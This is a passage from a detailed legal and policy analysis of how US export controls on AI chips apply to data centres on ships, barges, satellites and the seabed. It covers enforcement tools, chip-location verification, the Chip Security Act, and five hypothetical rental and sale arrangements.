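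When a barge is in port, BIS can ask the host government for access. On the high seas, it would have to deal with the flag state and the operator. Liberia and the Marshall Islands would probably cooperate, because both have close ties to the United States and companies based in Virginia run their ship registries.

BIS could make inspections a condition of the export licence. For example, it could require the operator to bring the ship to Yokohama once a year and let an official count the racks. This only helps if the shipment needs a licence, and it would not need one if the country requirements don't apply to a platform on the high seas and the buyer has no Chinese parent.

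Inspectors cannot visit a satellite in orbit. Another spacecraft can photograph it from outside, which may reveal its radiators and solar panels but not its chips. However, an astronaut can look at hardware inside a crewed station, such as Axiom's small computer on the International Space Station.

### Boarding and tracking ships

On the high seas, normally only a ship's flag state may board it and enforce the law. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows foreign warships to board without the flag state's consent for a few reasons, such as piracy, slave trading or a ship having no nationality. A suspected breach of US export controls is not one of these reasons. The United States has not joined the convention but accepts these rules as customary law.

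The United States has signed boarding agreements with 11 flag states, including Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands. The agreement with Liberia lets American officers board a suspect ship if the Liberian authorities don't answer a request within two hours. These agreements apply to ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction, missiles or related materials. A ship carrying a rack of H200s for commercial customers would not normally qualify, so the United States would have to ask Liberia for permission to board through ordinary channels and wait for an answer.

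A platform's flag barely affects whether a shipment of chips to mid-ocean needs a licence, but it matters a great deal for inspecting them. The US Coast Guard can board a US-flagged platform anywhere on the high seas without seeking permission, but it would almost certainly not get permission to board a Chinese-flagged one.

Closer to land, the coastal country can board ships in its ports and territorial sea, although passing ships have some rights that limit this. It can also enforce its customs laws on fixed installations farther out. A US official would need that country's help, as they would on land.

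An inspector also has to find the ship. International safety rules require ships of at least 300 gross tonnes on international voyages to carry a transponder that broadcasts their identity and position. The rules allow a captain to switch it off if the signal would endanger the ship, for instance by attracting pirates, but some crews switch it off for illegitimate reasons. At 12 knots, a ship with its transponder off for a week can travel 3,700 kilometres, farther than from Guam to Shanghai.

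Radar satellites can still detect a large vessel with its transponder off, though they can't always identify it. A working data centre is also harder to lose track of than a cargo of loose chips, because it needs a steady connection to its customers, who will notice if it goes offline for a week.

### Launch and radio licences

A US launch needs no export licence, but it needs other permissions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews the payload before a commercial launch, unless another agency is responsible for it. The applicant must identify the payload's owner and operator and describe its orbit and what it will do. The FAA consults the Defense and State Departments and can block the launch if the payload would harm national security or foreign policy.

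The FCC's radio licence lasts for years, so after launch the commission can keep imposing conditions, fine the company or, in a serious case, revoke the licence. Like the payload review, the licence concerns the satellite's owner and its operations, and neither process requires a list of the companies that will rent the chips.

This power depends heavily on the company's ties to the United States, as a case from 2018 shows. Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket after the FCC had refused permission, fearing they would be too small to track reliably. The commission could not bring the satellites back, but Swarm needed FCC licences for its planned business, so it agreed to pay $900,000 and to report its plans before future launches. The commission later licensed its full constellation. A company with no customers, staff or ground stations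 in the United States would have had less reason to settle.

Anyone can find out where a satellite is. The US Space Force publishes a catalogue of the orbits of most objects larger than about ten centimetres, and commercial firms and amateurs track many of them independently, so a satellite cannot hide its orbit for long. But the catalogue does not show when a satellite gets a new customer, or even when someone else starts sending its commands, because neither change alters the orbit.

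### Parts, software and connections

A data centre at sea still needs replacement parts from land. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days, a rate of about 9 faults per 100 chips a year. At that rate, a ship with 15,000 similar chips would have about 1,350 faults a year. Not every fault requires a new chip, but an operator that could no longer buy replacements would lose capacity month by month.

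Satellite owners do not replace chips in orbit, so cutting off the supply of parts affects only future satellites. But an operator that has to replace its satellites every five years depends on chipmakers and launch companies for as long as it stays in business.

Software gives the United States limited influence. Nvidia could refuse to support a customer or supply paid software, but the customer's chips would keep running on the software they already had. The government can't order Nvidia to switch the chips off unless they have a built-in mechanism for doing so. Nvidia opposed adding one in 2025, arguing that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

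Cutting the hardware's connection is a quicker way to enforce the rules. A ship beyond the reach of a cable needs a satellite link, often from an American company. A satellite needs ground stations, or a relay network that has them. The FCC licenses ground stations in the United States, and foreign governments license those in their own countries. Since a satellite passes over many countries, its owner may be able to replace a station in Alaska with one in Chile or South Africa.

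The EAR's broadest tool at this stage is General Prohibition 10. Morgan Lewis explains that it forbids anyone to finance, store, use, transport or otherwise service an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation connected to the item has occurred or is about to occur. A company that keeps operating a satellite after learning that the owner sold it illegally to a buyer in Shanghai could break the rule. So could a repair firm that keeps working on a barge after learning of a similar violation. It is less certain whether a company that only carries the data "services" the chips, but most American network operators would not want to risk a court case over it.

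General Prohibition 10 applies only if a violation has occurred or will occur. If a Norwegian owner hands over a rack to a Chinese buyer in mid-ocean, and the handover is not an export, reexport or transfer (in-country), a repair firm may be free to keep working on the rack.

| | Data centre on land | Ship on the high seas | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an official visit? | Yes, with the host government's consent | Usually only with the flag state's consent | No |
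| How easy is it to find? | Easy, if the address is genuine | Harder if it stops broadcasting | Very easy |
| Can an outsider see who uses the chips? | No | No | No |
| Does it need replacement chips? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What could cut it off? | The host country, suppliers, network companies | Suppliers, satellite links, ports | Radio regulators, ground stations, relay networks |

### Locating a chip by timing its replies

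If officials can't visit a chip, they may be able to make it prove roughly where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a digital signature made with a secret key that never leaves it. The server measures how long this takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message has to go both ways:

greatest possible distance = 300 km × round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2

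A round trip of one millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometres of the server. The true distance is usually shorter, because light travels about a third more slowly in glass fibre and network equipment adds delays. These delays can only make the chip seem farther away.

Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai can't answer a server in Singapore in less than 25 milliseconds. If the reply arrives in five milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres of Singapore and therefore not in Shanghai.

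Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that this method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, which corresponds to a timing error of only 0.2 milliseconds. The same report adds that a well-resourced adversary might still make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

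A ship's movement hardly affects the timing measurement, since at 15 knots it travels less than a centimetre in a millisecond. Near the coast, however, legal boundaries are closer together than timing can measure. The territorial sea is only 22 kilometres wide, and the strait between Singapore and Johor is about one kilometre across. Timing could not show whether a barge was in Malaysian waters, in Singapore's or outside both.

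In mid-ocean, the satellite link adds most of the delay. A traditional communications satellite orbits at 35,786 kilometres, and a message to the ship and back travels at least four times that distance, which takes at least 477 milliseconds. For that delay, the formula gives a limit of about 71,600 kilometres. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so this limit does not rule out any location.

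With a link through low orbit, the method becomes useful again. If a server in Honolulu receives a ship's reply 40 milliseconds after querying it, the ship must be within 6,000 kilometres. That rules out Shanghai, about 7,900 kilometres away, but not California or much of the North Pacific. The test can therefore show that the chips have not reached China, but it cannot locate the ship closely enough to send an inspector. The ship's own GPS receiver is far more precise, but it helps only if the inspector has reason to trust what the crew reports.

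When a satellite orbiting at 550 kilometres is directly above a ground station, a signal takes at least 3.7 milliseconds to travel there and back. When the satellite is on the horizon, it is about 2,700 kilometres away and the round trip takes at least 18 milliseconds. As the satellite crosses the sky, which takes about 12 minutes, the round trip gets predictably shorter and then longer.

Two stations can prove that the chip is in orbit, but one cannot, because a chip on the ground nearby could delay its replies to seem farther away. Suppose the stations are 5,000 kilometres apart along the satellite's path, and the same chip answers each of them in under four milliseconds, 12 minutes apart. The chip was within 600 kilometres of each station when it replied, so it must have moved at least 3,800 kilometres in those 12 minutes. That is about 19,000 kilometres an hour, faster than any ship or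 aircraft can travel.

Officials could use this to confirm that a particular chip went up with a particular satellite and was not diverted before launch. After launch, the chip's location has little to do with export controls. A satellite at this height circles the Earth about 15 times a day and, in many orbits, regularly passes over China. Passing over Shanghai does not deliver the chip to anyone there, but a customer in Shanghai can use it remotely even while it is over Brazil.

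### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some form of location check mandatory. The Chip Security Act would require a security mechanism for exported AI chips that helps show whether someone has diverted them. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options are inspections, statements from companies and signals from the chips.

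The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. Nvidia did not confirm this to the magazine that interviewed Foster. Nvidia's announcements since then make it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for its newer chips.

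The bill is close to becoming law. In July, Beijing denounced the plan to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the plan needed from lawmakers, as Faisal reports in the article on the defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but in early December 2026 it still had to pass this one, and the President had to sign it.

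The version that a House committee approved in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that this is too slow. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, also points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which should be random or at very short notice so that nobody can move the chips first. This criticism seems right for a warehouse, but it would be much harder for an inspector to surprise a ship a thousand kilometres from land, so signals from the chips would be more useful there.

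The committee's wording has a larger problem at sea and in orbit. It covers chips exported, reexported or transferred "to or within a foreign country". A shipment to a drifting platform may not be going to a foreign country, and launching a chip from Florida is not an export. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, wants every exported chip to carry a tag showing which country it went to, Faisal reports. There might be no country to list on the tag of a chip on a platform or satellite.

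The wording may matter less in practice, because chipmakers are unlikely to design one version of a chip for export and another for launch from Florida. If the Commerce Department chose to rely on signals from the chips, most new chips would probably be able to send them, but the operator of an American satellite might not be required to turn the function on.

### What Nvidia has promised

On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that verifies the identity and location of their chips. The tool uses server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It already covers more than 100,000 chips. BIS can use the tool's records in its audits, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia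 export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026).

Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery, to apply the new remote access rule worldwide and to appoint a chief compliance officer. It gave no start date for the tracking requirement and did not say what will happen to a company that refuses.

Some of its partners worry about the burden on honest buyers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now face another layer of compliance (*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). He was still willing to install the tool if it helped them get chips.

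A Japanese company renting out chips on a converted ship would presumably count as a neocloud outside the United States, so Nvidia could require it to use the tool. The requirement does not cover SpaceX or Starcloud, which are American, wherever their satellites or customers are. Fleet Intelligence also relies on signed reports, which Nvidia supports only for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to Voltgrid News. Kyber Galaxy should therefore be able to send such reports from orbit, but the H100 that Starcloud launched in 2025 cannot.

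## Five arrangements tested against the rules

Without a BIS licence, an American company can launch satellites full of covered chips from Florida and rent them to a company in Shanghai, but it can't sell that company even one of the satellites, because the sale is an export and the rental isn't. Most of the doubtful cases at sea and in orbit also depend on whether somebody has made an export, a reexport or a transfer (in-country).

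In each of the five hypothetical arrangements below, the customers are commercial AI companies that are not on the Entity List. The same questions apply to each arrangement. Is the hardware subject to the EAR? Did one of those three events occur? Which country is the destination? Does an end-use control or the headquarters test apply? Who could enforce the rules?

### American satellites rented to a Chinese company

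A company in Texas launches 20 satellites from Florida, each carrying a rack of 72 Rubin chips, and rents all the chips to an AI developer in Shanghai. The chips' combined TPP is about 202 million, 17 times the threshold in section 744.24, the new control on remote access.

The chips are subject to the EAR, but the launch is not an export, and BIS has treated computing capacity as a service outside the EAR since 2009. Section 744.24 requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer chips to a data centre that serves large Chinese customers. Nobody has exported, reexported or transferred the chips, so there is no destination country and no licence to apply for. The headquarters test doesn't apply either. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) describes it as a requirement for exporting chips "to entities" headquartered in the restricted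 countries, and the Shanghai developer receives no chips.

The launch exclusion is written into the rules. BIS has not said how section 744.24 applies to satellites, so the conclusion that the rental needs no licence is an inference, though a strong one.

Small changes to the facts would alter the result. If a factory in Korea built the satellites, sending the chips there from Taiwan would be a reexport, and the supplier would need a licence if it knew about the Shanghai contract. If the contract let the developer command the satellites as well as use their chips, the Texas company might have transferred control of a spacecraft to China, which is an export.

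BIS might also look at what the company sends to its satellites by radio, because section 744.24 covers software associated with the chips. But that software is mostly for designing and making chips, and a satellite operator rarely needs to transmit it.

The government could still discourage the deal informally. On 3 September 2026 SpaceX, Blue Origin, Stoke Space and Starcloud withdrew from a French space summit. French officials blamed pressure from the Trump administration, according to *The cloud is moving into orbit*, an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. A company that depends on government launch contracts and radio licences would probably listen to a similar request about a customer in Shanghai.

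### The same customer in Virginia

Suppose the Texas company put the same 1,440 chips in a building in Virginia and rented them to the same developer. The chips would not leave the United States, so there would be no export. A change of customer would not be a transfer (in-country), which can happen only within a foreign country. Section 744.24 would not require a licence, even though it covers data centres "wherever located".

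| | Virginia | Satellites launched from Florida | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is sending the chips there from the United States an export? | No | No | Yes |
| Is a later switch to a Chinese customer a transfer (in-country)? | No | No, on a literal reading | Yes |
| Does section 744.24 require a licence above the threshold? | No | No, on a literal reading | Yes |
| Is selling the hardware to a Chinese company, without moving it, an export, reexport or transfer? | No | Yes, if the sale is of the whole satellite | Yes |

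Orbit therefore gives the Chinese developer no legal advantage over Virginia. The ownership rules are stricter in orbit, because the EAR treat the sale of a spacecraft to a Chinese company as an export even if the spacecraft does not move, and they have no such rule for servers in a building. The satellites' chips are also harder to smuggle, because nobody can bring them to Shanghai, whereas somebody could load the Virginia servers onto a truck.

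A Chinese developer whose Norwegian supplier cannot get a licence could rent the same computing power from an American satellite operator. But it could also rent servers in Virginia, which already exist and cost less to run. Both options are open because BIS does not control remote access to chips in the United States, and chips launched from there are treated the same way in orbit.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may have left out American data centres because it can already question American companies and search their buildings. In its press release, BIS also described the rule as dealing with "data centers in third countries", which excludes a server in Virginia. Congress may take a different view, since the proposed Remote Access Security Act is meant to close, in Latham & Watkins's words, "what some perceive as a gap" in the controls.

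### A Gulf satellite launched from India

A company in Abu Dhabi buys a rack of covered chips made in Arizona, builds a satellite around it at home and ships the satellite to India for launch.

BIS has the most control over the first step. The chips are subject to the EAR and need a licence for the United Arab Emirates. The headquarters test does not apply, because the buyer and its parent are Emirati.

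The trip to India is a reexport only if the satellite is itself subject to the EAR. American content counts toward the 25 percent limit only if it would need a licence for the destination, and covered chips don't need one for India. Suppose the chips cost $4 million and the finished satellite is worth $12 million, with no other American parts. The chips make up a third of the satellite's value, but the controlled share is zero if India is the only destination.

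BIS could reply that a satellite has two destinations, the country of launch and the country that will control it afterwards. The chips need a licence for the Emirates, so on that view the satellite is subject to the EAR and needs a licence or a licence exception to go to India. If the same chips were in a $20 million satellite, their share would be 20 percent and the satellite would fall outside the EAR on either view. BIS has applied the idea of two destinations to exports of complete satellites, but hasn't said whether it also applies when a foreign builder calculates the share of American content in a satellite.

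The launch from India is not an export, since the exclusion is not limited to American launch sites.

The Gulf company's customers matter under section 744.24 if the supplier knows about them when it ships the chips. One satellite with 72 Rubin chips could serve Chinese customers exclusively and remain below the threshold, but a second satellite working with it would put the pair above it. The satellites' value would not matter, because this control has no de minimis limit.

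If the company finds its Chinese customers only after launch, there may be no new event for section 744.24 to cover. BIS can prevent this problem by making the original export licence conditional on the company keeping its Chinese customers below the threshold for as long as the chips work. Breaking a licence condition is itself a violation of the EAR, so BIS would not have to show that a transfer had taken place. It couldn't turn the satellite off, but it could fine the company and refuse to license its next order.

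This makes the Gulf satellite easier to control than the American ones, which may never have needed a licence that BIS could attach a condition to.

### A barge that changes customers

A company in Singapore owns and runs a Liberian-flagged barge on the high seas with 3,000 H200s on board. Its customers are Japanese when the chips arrive. A year later, the company replaces those customers with an AI developer in Shanghai, which rents all 3,000 chips. The chips have a combined TPP of 47.5 million, almost four times the threshold.

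The chips are subject to the EAR, and shipping them from California to the barge was an export. If BIS's 2024 note on platforms in international waters covers data centres, the supplier needed a licence for Singapore, and BIS could have attached a condition about later customers. Section 744.24 did not apply to the shipment if the supplier knew nothing of the later plan.

The argument that the new contract needs no licence is short:

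1. Section 744.24 requires a licence only for an export, a reexport or a transfer (in-country).
2. The chips stay on the barge in the same place when the customer changes, so there is no export or reexport.
3. A transfer (in-country) is a change in end use or end user "within the same foreign country".
4. The high seas are not in any country.
5. The change of customer is therefore not a transfer (in-country) and needs no licence.

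The text of the rules settles the first and third steps, and the second is hard to dispute. BIS's best chance is to challenge the fourth by treating the barge as if it were in a country.

### What the rule's wording supports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) plainly wanted to cover data centres that change customers. BIS writes in the rule's background section that if a data centre starts supplying Chinese companies after the original export, somebody "will be required to obtain a license". The passage has no exception for ships or satellites, and the words "wherever located" also suggest that BIS wanted to cover every location.

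But the background section says the licence is needed by the owner, the operator "or other party making the transfer", which implies that somebody is making a transfer. Morrison Foerster read the provision the same way, as covering "subsequent reexports and in-country transfers". The words "wherever located" describe the data centre and do not create a new kind of event that requires a licence. They still have a clear use on this reading, because they cover chips that an exporter ships directly to a barge on the high seas.

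BIS has used broader language when it wanted a rule to apply everywhere. In BIS's January 2025 *AI Diffusion Rule*, the destination test for the advanced computing rule covers items going to "any location worldwide". BIS could have used those words to define a transfer, but it has kept "within the same foreign country". BIS's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers* repeats that phrase when it excludes certain transfers of technology within the same foreign country among people who are not foreigners. The repetition adds little to the definition, but it suggests that BIS thinks of these transfers as happening inside a country.

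Probably nobody meant to exclude the high seas. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the definition in 2016, it was trying to make its terms clearer and more consistent with the ITAR. This history helps BIS more on the question of what the drafters wanted than on whether a company could know from the text that it needed a licence.

Law firms mostly agree on how far the new rule goes in general. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule does not "entirely upend" BIS's old position on cloud computing but "materially narrows" it. That fits a rule about supplying chips for a purpose better than one about the service itself. In its press release, BIS describes the aim as aligning the treatment of remote access with the controls on physical shipment. If the two match, a gap in what counts as a shipment or transfer will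 also be a gap in the control on remote access.

### Whether a barge can be "in" a country

The *Lotus* case of 1927, about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, might help BIS. The Permanent Court of International Justice treated events on a ship on the high seas as if they had happened in the territory of its flag state. On this view, the barge is in Liberia, so the Shanghai developer replaces the Japanese customers within the same foreign country, and the operator needs a licence.

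The US Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument four years earlier. In *Cunard v. Mellon*, it held that the ban on alcohol in the United States and its territory did not apply to American passenger ships on the high seas, and called the idea that a ship is part of its country's territory "a figure of speech, a metaphor". An American court interpreting the words "within the same foreign country" would probably find this case more persuasive than *Lotus*.

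Using the flag would also be awkward for BIS because the 2024 note is based on a platform's owner and operator, not its flag. BIS could argue that a barge it treats as Singapore for deliveries is also Singapore for changes of customer. That argument would build on existing practice, since BIS and the Census Bureau have both considered who owns or operates a platform for years.

The note, however, only determines which country an item sent to a platform is going to. It does not place the platform inside that country. A company in Osaka can send a parcel to a Singaporean ship that is not in Singapore. BIS would have to take a further step to treat the platform as inside the country, and it has not done so in the note or in section 744.24.

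If BIS took that step, its practice of assigning sites to their owner's country might resolve the case of the Singaporean barge, but not that of the 20 American satellites. A company in Texas owns the satellites, so their owner's country is the United States, which is not a foreign country. BIS would have to treat them like the servers in Virginia.

The literal reading seems better for both, though the barge is the closer case because BIS can point to an established practice and to the rule's evident purpose. Under the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Kisor v. Wilkie*, courts defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation only if the wording is genuinely ambiguous. In a criminal case, real doubt about what a law covers should favour the defendant.

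Operators may have to wait a long time for a court's answer. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from most of the ordinary law on challenging agency rules, so a court would probably consider the issue only after BIS had tried to penalise someone. A cautious company would ask BIS for an advisory opinion first, and BIS might well reply that it needs a licence.

### Acting without a transfer

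BIS's main way around the problem is to limit what US persons do under section 744.6, because those limits apply even without an export, reexport or transfer. They would cover an American satellite company that knowingly rented chips to Chinese military intelligence. They don't cover a contract with an ordinary AI developer, and they wouldn't bind the barge's Singaporean owner in any case, although they could bind an American engineer on the crew.

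BIS proposed widening these limits in July 2024. *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) would add controls on "military-support end users" and change the existing controls on military and intelligence users. A companion proposal would restrict American support for foreign security services. These changes would affect a Chinese cloud customer that also worked for the army, but not a company building a commercial chatbot.

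BIS has interpreted the US-person rules broadly before. In October 2022 it told US persons that they needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips at certain factories in China, including ones that made chips for civilian customers. It reasoned that the chips could contribute to weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS could use the same reasoning to require a licence for renting very large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Its stated reasons for section 744.24, which include cyberespionage and weapons design, would provide much of the justification. The requirement would cover the satellites and the Virginia building, at least while US persons ran them.

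The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could put the Singaporean company on the Entity List. The 2018 act, as BIS summarised it in its November rule on affiliates, allows the government to list foreign persons it determines to be a threat to national security or foreign policy, without proving that they broke a rule. Once listed, the barge operator would need a licence for replacement chips, network equipment and perhaps ordinary laptops. Under the rule on remote access, countries that "tolerate evasion" could also face import restrictions or stricter licence requirements for chips. Singapore has good reason to avoid these penalties and could press the operator to drop its customer.

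Even without a listing, the operator would have trouble getting replacement chips. Each new chip for the barge is an export, and by then the supplier can see that a Shanghai company is renting the whole data centre, so section 744.24 would require a licence. At the failure rate Meta reported for its H100s, the barge would have about 270 faults a year. The operator wouldn't need a licence to keep its Chinese customer, but it couldn't easily maintain the service without one.

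An American satellite operator avoids this problem even when its satellites wear out, because it can buy replacements in the United States and launch them from Florida.

### An American satellite sold to a Chinese company

The Texas company now sells one of its 20 satellites to a company in Shanghai while it is in orbit.

The satellite is subject to the EAR, and selling it to a Chinese buyer is an export to China even though nothing is shipped. BIS couldn't approve the sale without a presidential waiver of the 2013 ban. The law on these points is settled, and it is clearer here than in the other four arrangements.

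The seller also needs the FCC's consent to transfer the satellite's American radio licence. If a Chinese group tried to buy the whole Texas company, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign takeovers for security risks, could recommend that the President block the deal. The seller has offices, staff and assets in the United States, so several agencies could stop or punish the sale without access to the satellite.

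BIS would have more trouble applying the rules if the buyer were a Singapore subsidiary of the Shanghai company, or if the sale were of a computing module on a satellite that its American operator still controlled.

An unlicensed buyer would also get less than it paid for, because American companies could not lawfully help it run the satellite once they knew about the violation. Under the first arrangement, the same buyer can legally rent all the computing power it needs without the risk of owning the satellite. The Texas company can end a rental, which may justify stricter rules for sales but doesn't justify having no limit on rentals.

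### Chinese chips in orbit or on the seabed

A Chinese operator buys AI chips from a Chinese manufacturer and puts half of them on satellites and half in a module on the seabed off Hainan.

Whether the chips are subject to the EAR depends on how the factory made them, and most advanced Chinese factories have American machines. Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 780 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. That gives it a TPP of roughly 12,500, well above the 4,800 threshold for covered chips. If it came from a plant with essential American equipment, it would be subject to the EAR under the advanced computing rule.

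In that case the manufacturer's sale to the operator could be a transfer (in-country), because it changes the end user within China. The headquarters test also applies, because both companies are Chinese. On paper they would need a BIS licence even for a Chinese chip installed in Chinese waters. Lowering the module to the seabed would not change the destination, since the site is in China's territorial sea. Launching the other chips from China would not be an export, but it would follow a sale that needed a licence.

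In practice BIS can't enforce this, since Chinese officials would not help it inspect the factory. It can only warn foreign companies not to use the chips or restrict the machines and spare parts the factory needs. These measures work as well against a data centre in Beijing as against a satellite, so the operator gains nothing by moving the chips offshore or into orbit.

An early version of this arrangement already exists. According to the Lowy Institute, Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications runs what it calls the world's first orbital computing cloud. Users can submit tasks, install software and get results through a system that connects satellites, ground stations and data centres on land. Its uses so far include data processing and 6G trials. The university counted more than 100 users and hundreds of computing jobs by September 2026, which is a tiny amount of work for a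 cloud service. Still, a foreign customer may one day have a Chinese alternative to an American orbital data centre, whatever BIS decides about American chips.

### The wider debate about space

Most of the published debate is about whether rules written for the ground apply in space at all. *Space-based Data Centers*, published by the Disruptive Competition Project, a technology trade association's website, reports a general assumption in the United States that they do. It adds that many of these rules "are not practically applicable or enforceable" for space technology.

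This assumption doesn't settle the first arrangement, although it sounds helpful to BIS. The nearest equivalent on the ground to an American satellite is an American data centre, which doesn't need a licence under section 744.24. An official who made the same assumption but compared the satellite to a data centre in Norway would conclude that a licence is required.

The article also raises the concern that satellite companies will register in whichever country has the loosest rules, as shipowners do. Registration matters less for export controls than this suggests, because changing it does not change where a satellite's chips came from, and the headquarters test applies regardless of the flag. A company that wanted to escape BIS's rules would gain more by avoiding exports and transfers than by registering its satellites in a country with looser rules.

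It may also be unclear which country a shared orbital service belongs to. The Lowy Institute gives the example of data from one country's satellite passing through another company's hardware in orbit and then through ground stations elsewhere. A rule based on the owner's country would be easy to apply to the 20 American satellites but much harder to apply to a joint venture.

### Amendments that would close the openings

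For the barge, BIS could add a sentence to section 744.7 treating a data centre, vessel or platform outside every country's territory as being in the country of the company that operates it, for transfers as well as deliveries. A switch to a Chinese customer would then be a transfer within Singapore. The same sentence could cover foreign-owned satellites, including the one from Abu Dhabi.

It would be cleaner to change the definition itself. A transfer could be any change in end use or end user "outside the United States", which would cover the high seas and orbit without treating a barge as if it were in Singapore. But the 2018 act describes an in-country transfer in much the same words as the EAR do, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) bases its rules on its power over "the export, reexport, and in-country transfer" of items. BIS might therefore need Congress to change the phrase.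 The Disruptive Competition Project says of space rules in general that, since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, agencies have had less room to regulate without clear instructions from Congress.

For the American satellites, the Remote Access Security Act would work better than either change, because nobody would have to decide whether a satellite is in a country. The Act would also cover chips in Virginia data centers. Using the new power only for satellites would achieve little, because Chinese customers could rent chips on the ground instead.

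BIS could act sooner with another notice to US persons like the one of 2022, although that would not cover the Singaporean barge.

The US government could also license the satellite's activities. The Outer Space Treaty requires countries to authorise and supervise private missions. The United States has no specific rules for orbital data centres, though the Commerce Department's Office of Space Commerce has proposed a framework for authorising new kinds of mission. The government could use such an authorisation to limit an operator's Chinese customers. A launch still wouldn't be an export, but the operator would need permission to run its service.

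The spacecraft definitions need smaller changes. BIS could close the gaps left in the fourth arrangement by adding computing payloads to the definitions, mentioning Macau and considering a buyer's ultimate parent company. For the Gulf satellite, BIS mainly needs to write good conditions into the first licence, which it can do without an amendment. No American amendment would do much to restrict Chinese operators that use Chinese chips.

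The table gives the result for each arrangement under the rules as they stand in December 2026.

| Arrangement | Subject to the EAR? | Export, reexport or transfer? | Destination | End-use control or headquarters test? | Who could enforce it? | How certain is the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. American satellites rented to a Chinese company | Yes | No | None | No, unless the customer is military or similar | BIS and the FCC, but there is no licence requirement to enforce | The launch exclusion is settled; the rest is a strong inference |
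| 2. Gulf satellite launched from India | The chips, yes; the satellite, perhaps | Yes, when the chips go to the Gulf; perhaps when the satellite goes to India | The Emirates, and perhaps India | Section 744.24, if the supplier knows of large Chinese customers | BIS, through the first licence and later orders | The first licence is settled; BIS has not answered how to count the chips for India |
| 3. Singaporean barge that switches to Chinese customers | Yes | Yes, at delivery; probably not at the switch | Singapore, if the 2024 note covers data centres | Section 744.24, if the switch is a transfer | BIS, through replacement chips and the Entity List; Singapore and Liberia | BIS has not answered either of the two main questions |
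| 4. American satellite sold in orbit to a Chinese company | Yes | Yes | China | Not needed, because the country rules already require a licence | BIS, the FCC and American courts | Settled text |
| 5. Chinese chips in orbit or on the seabed | Only with a sufficient link to American technology | Perhaps, when the chips change hands in China | China | Headquarters test, if the chips are subject to the EAR | Nobody in practice, except through pressure on suppliers and foreign users | The test is settled; the facts about each factory are often unclear |
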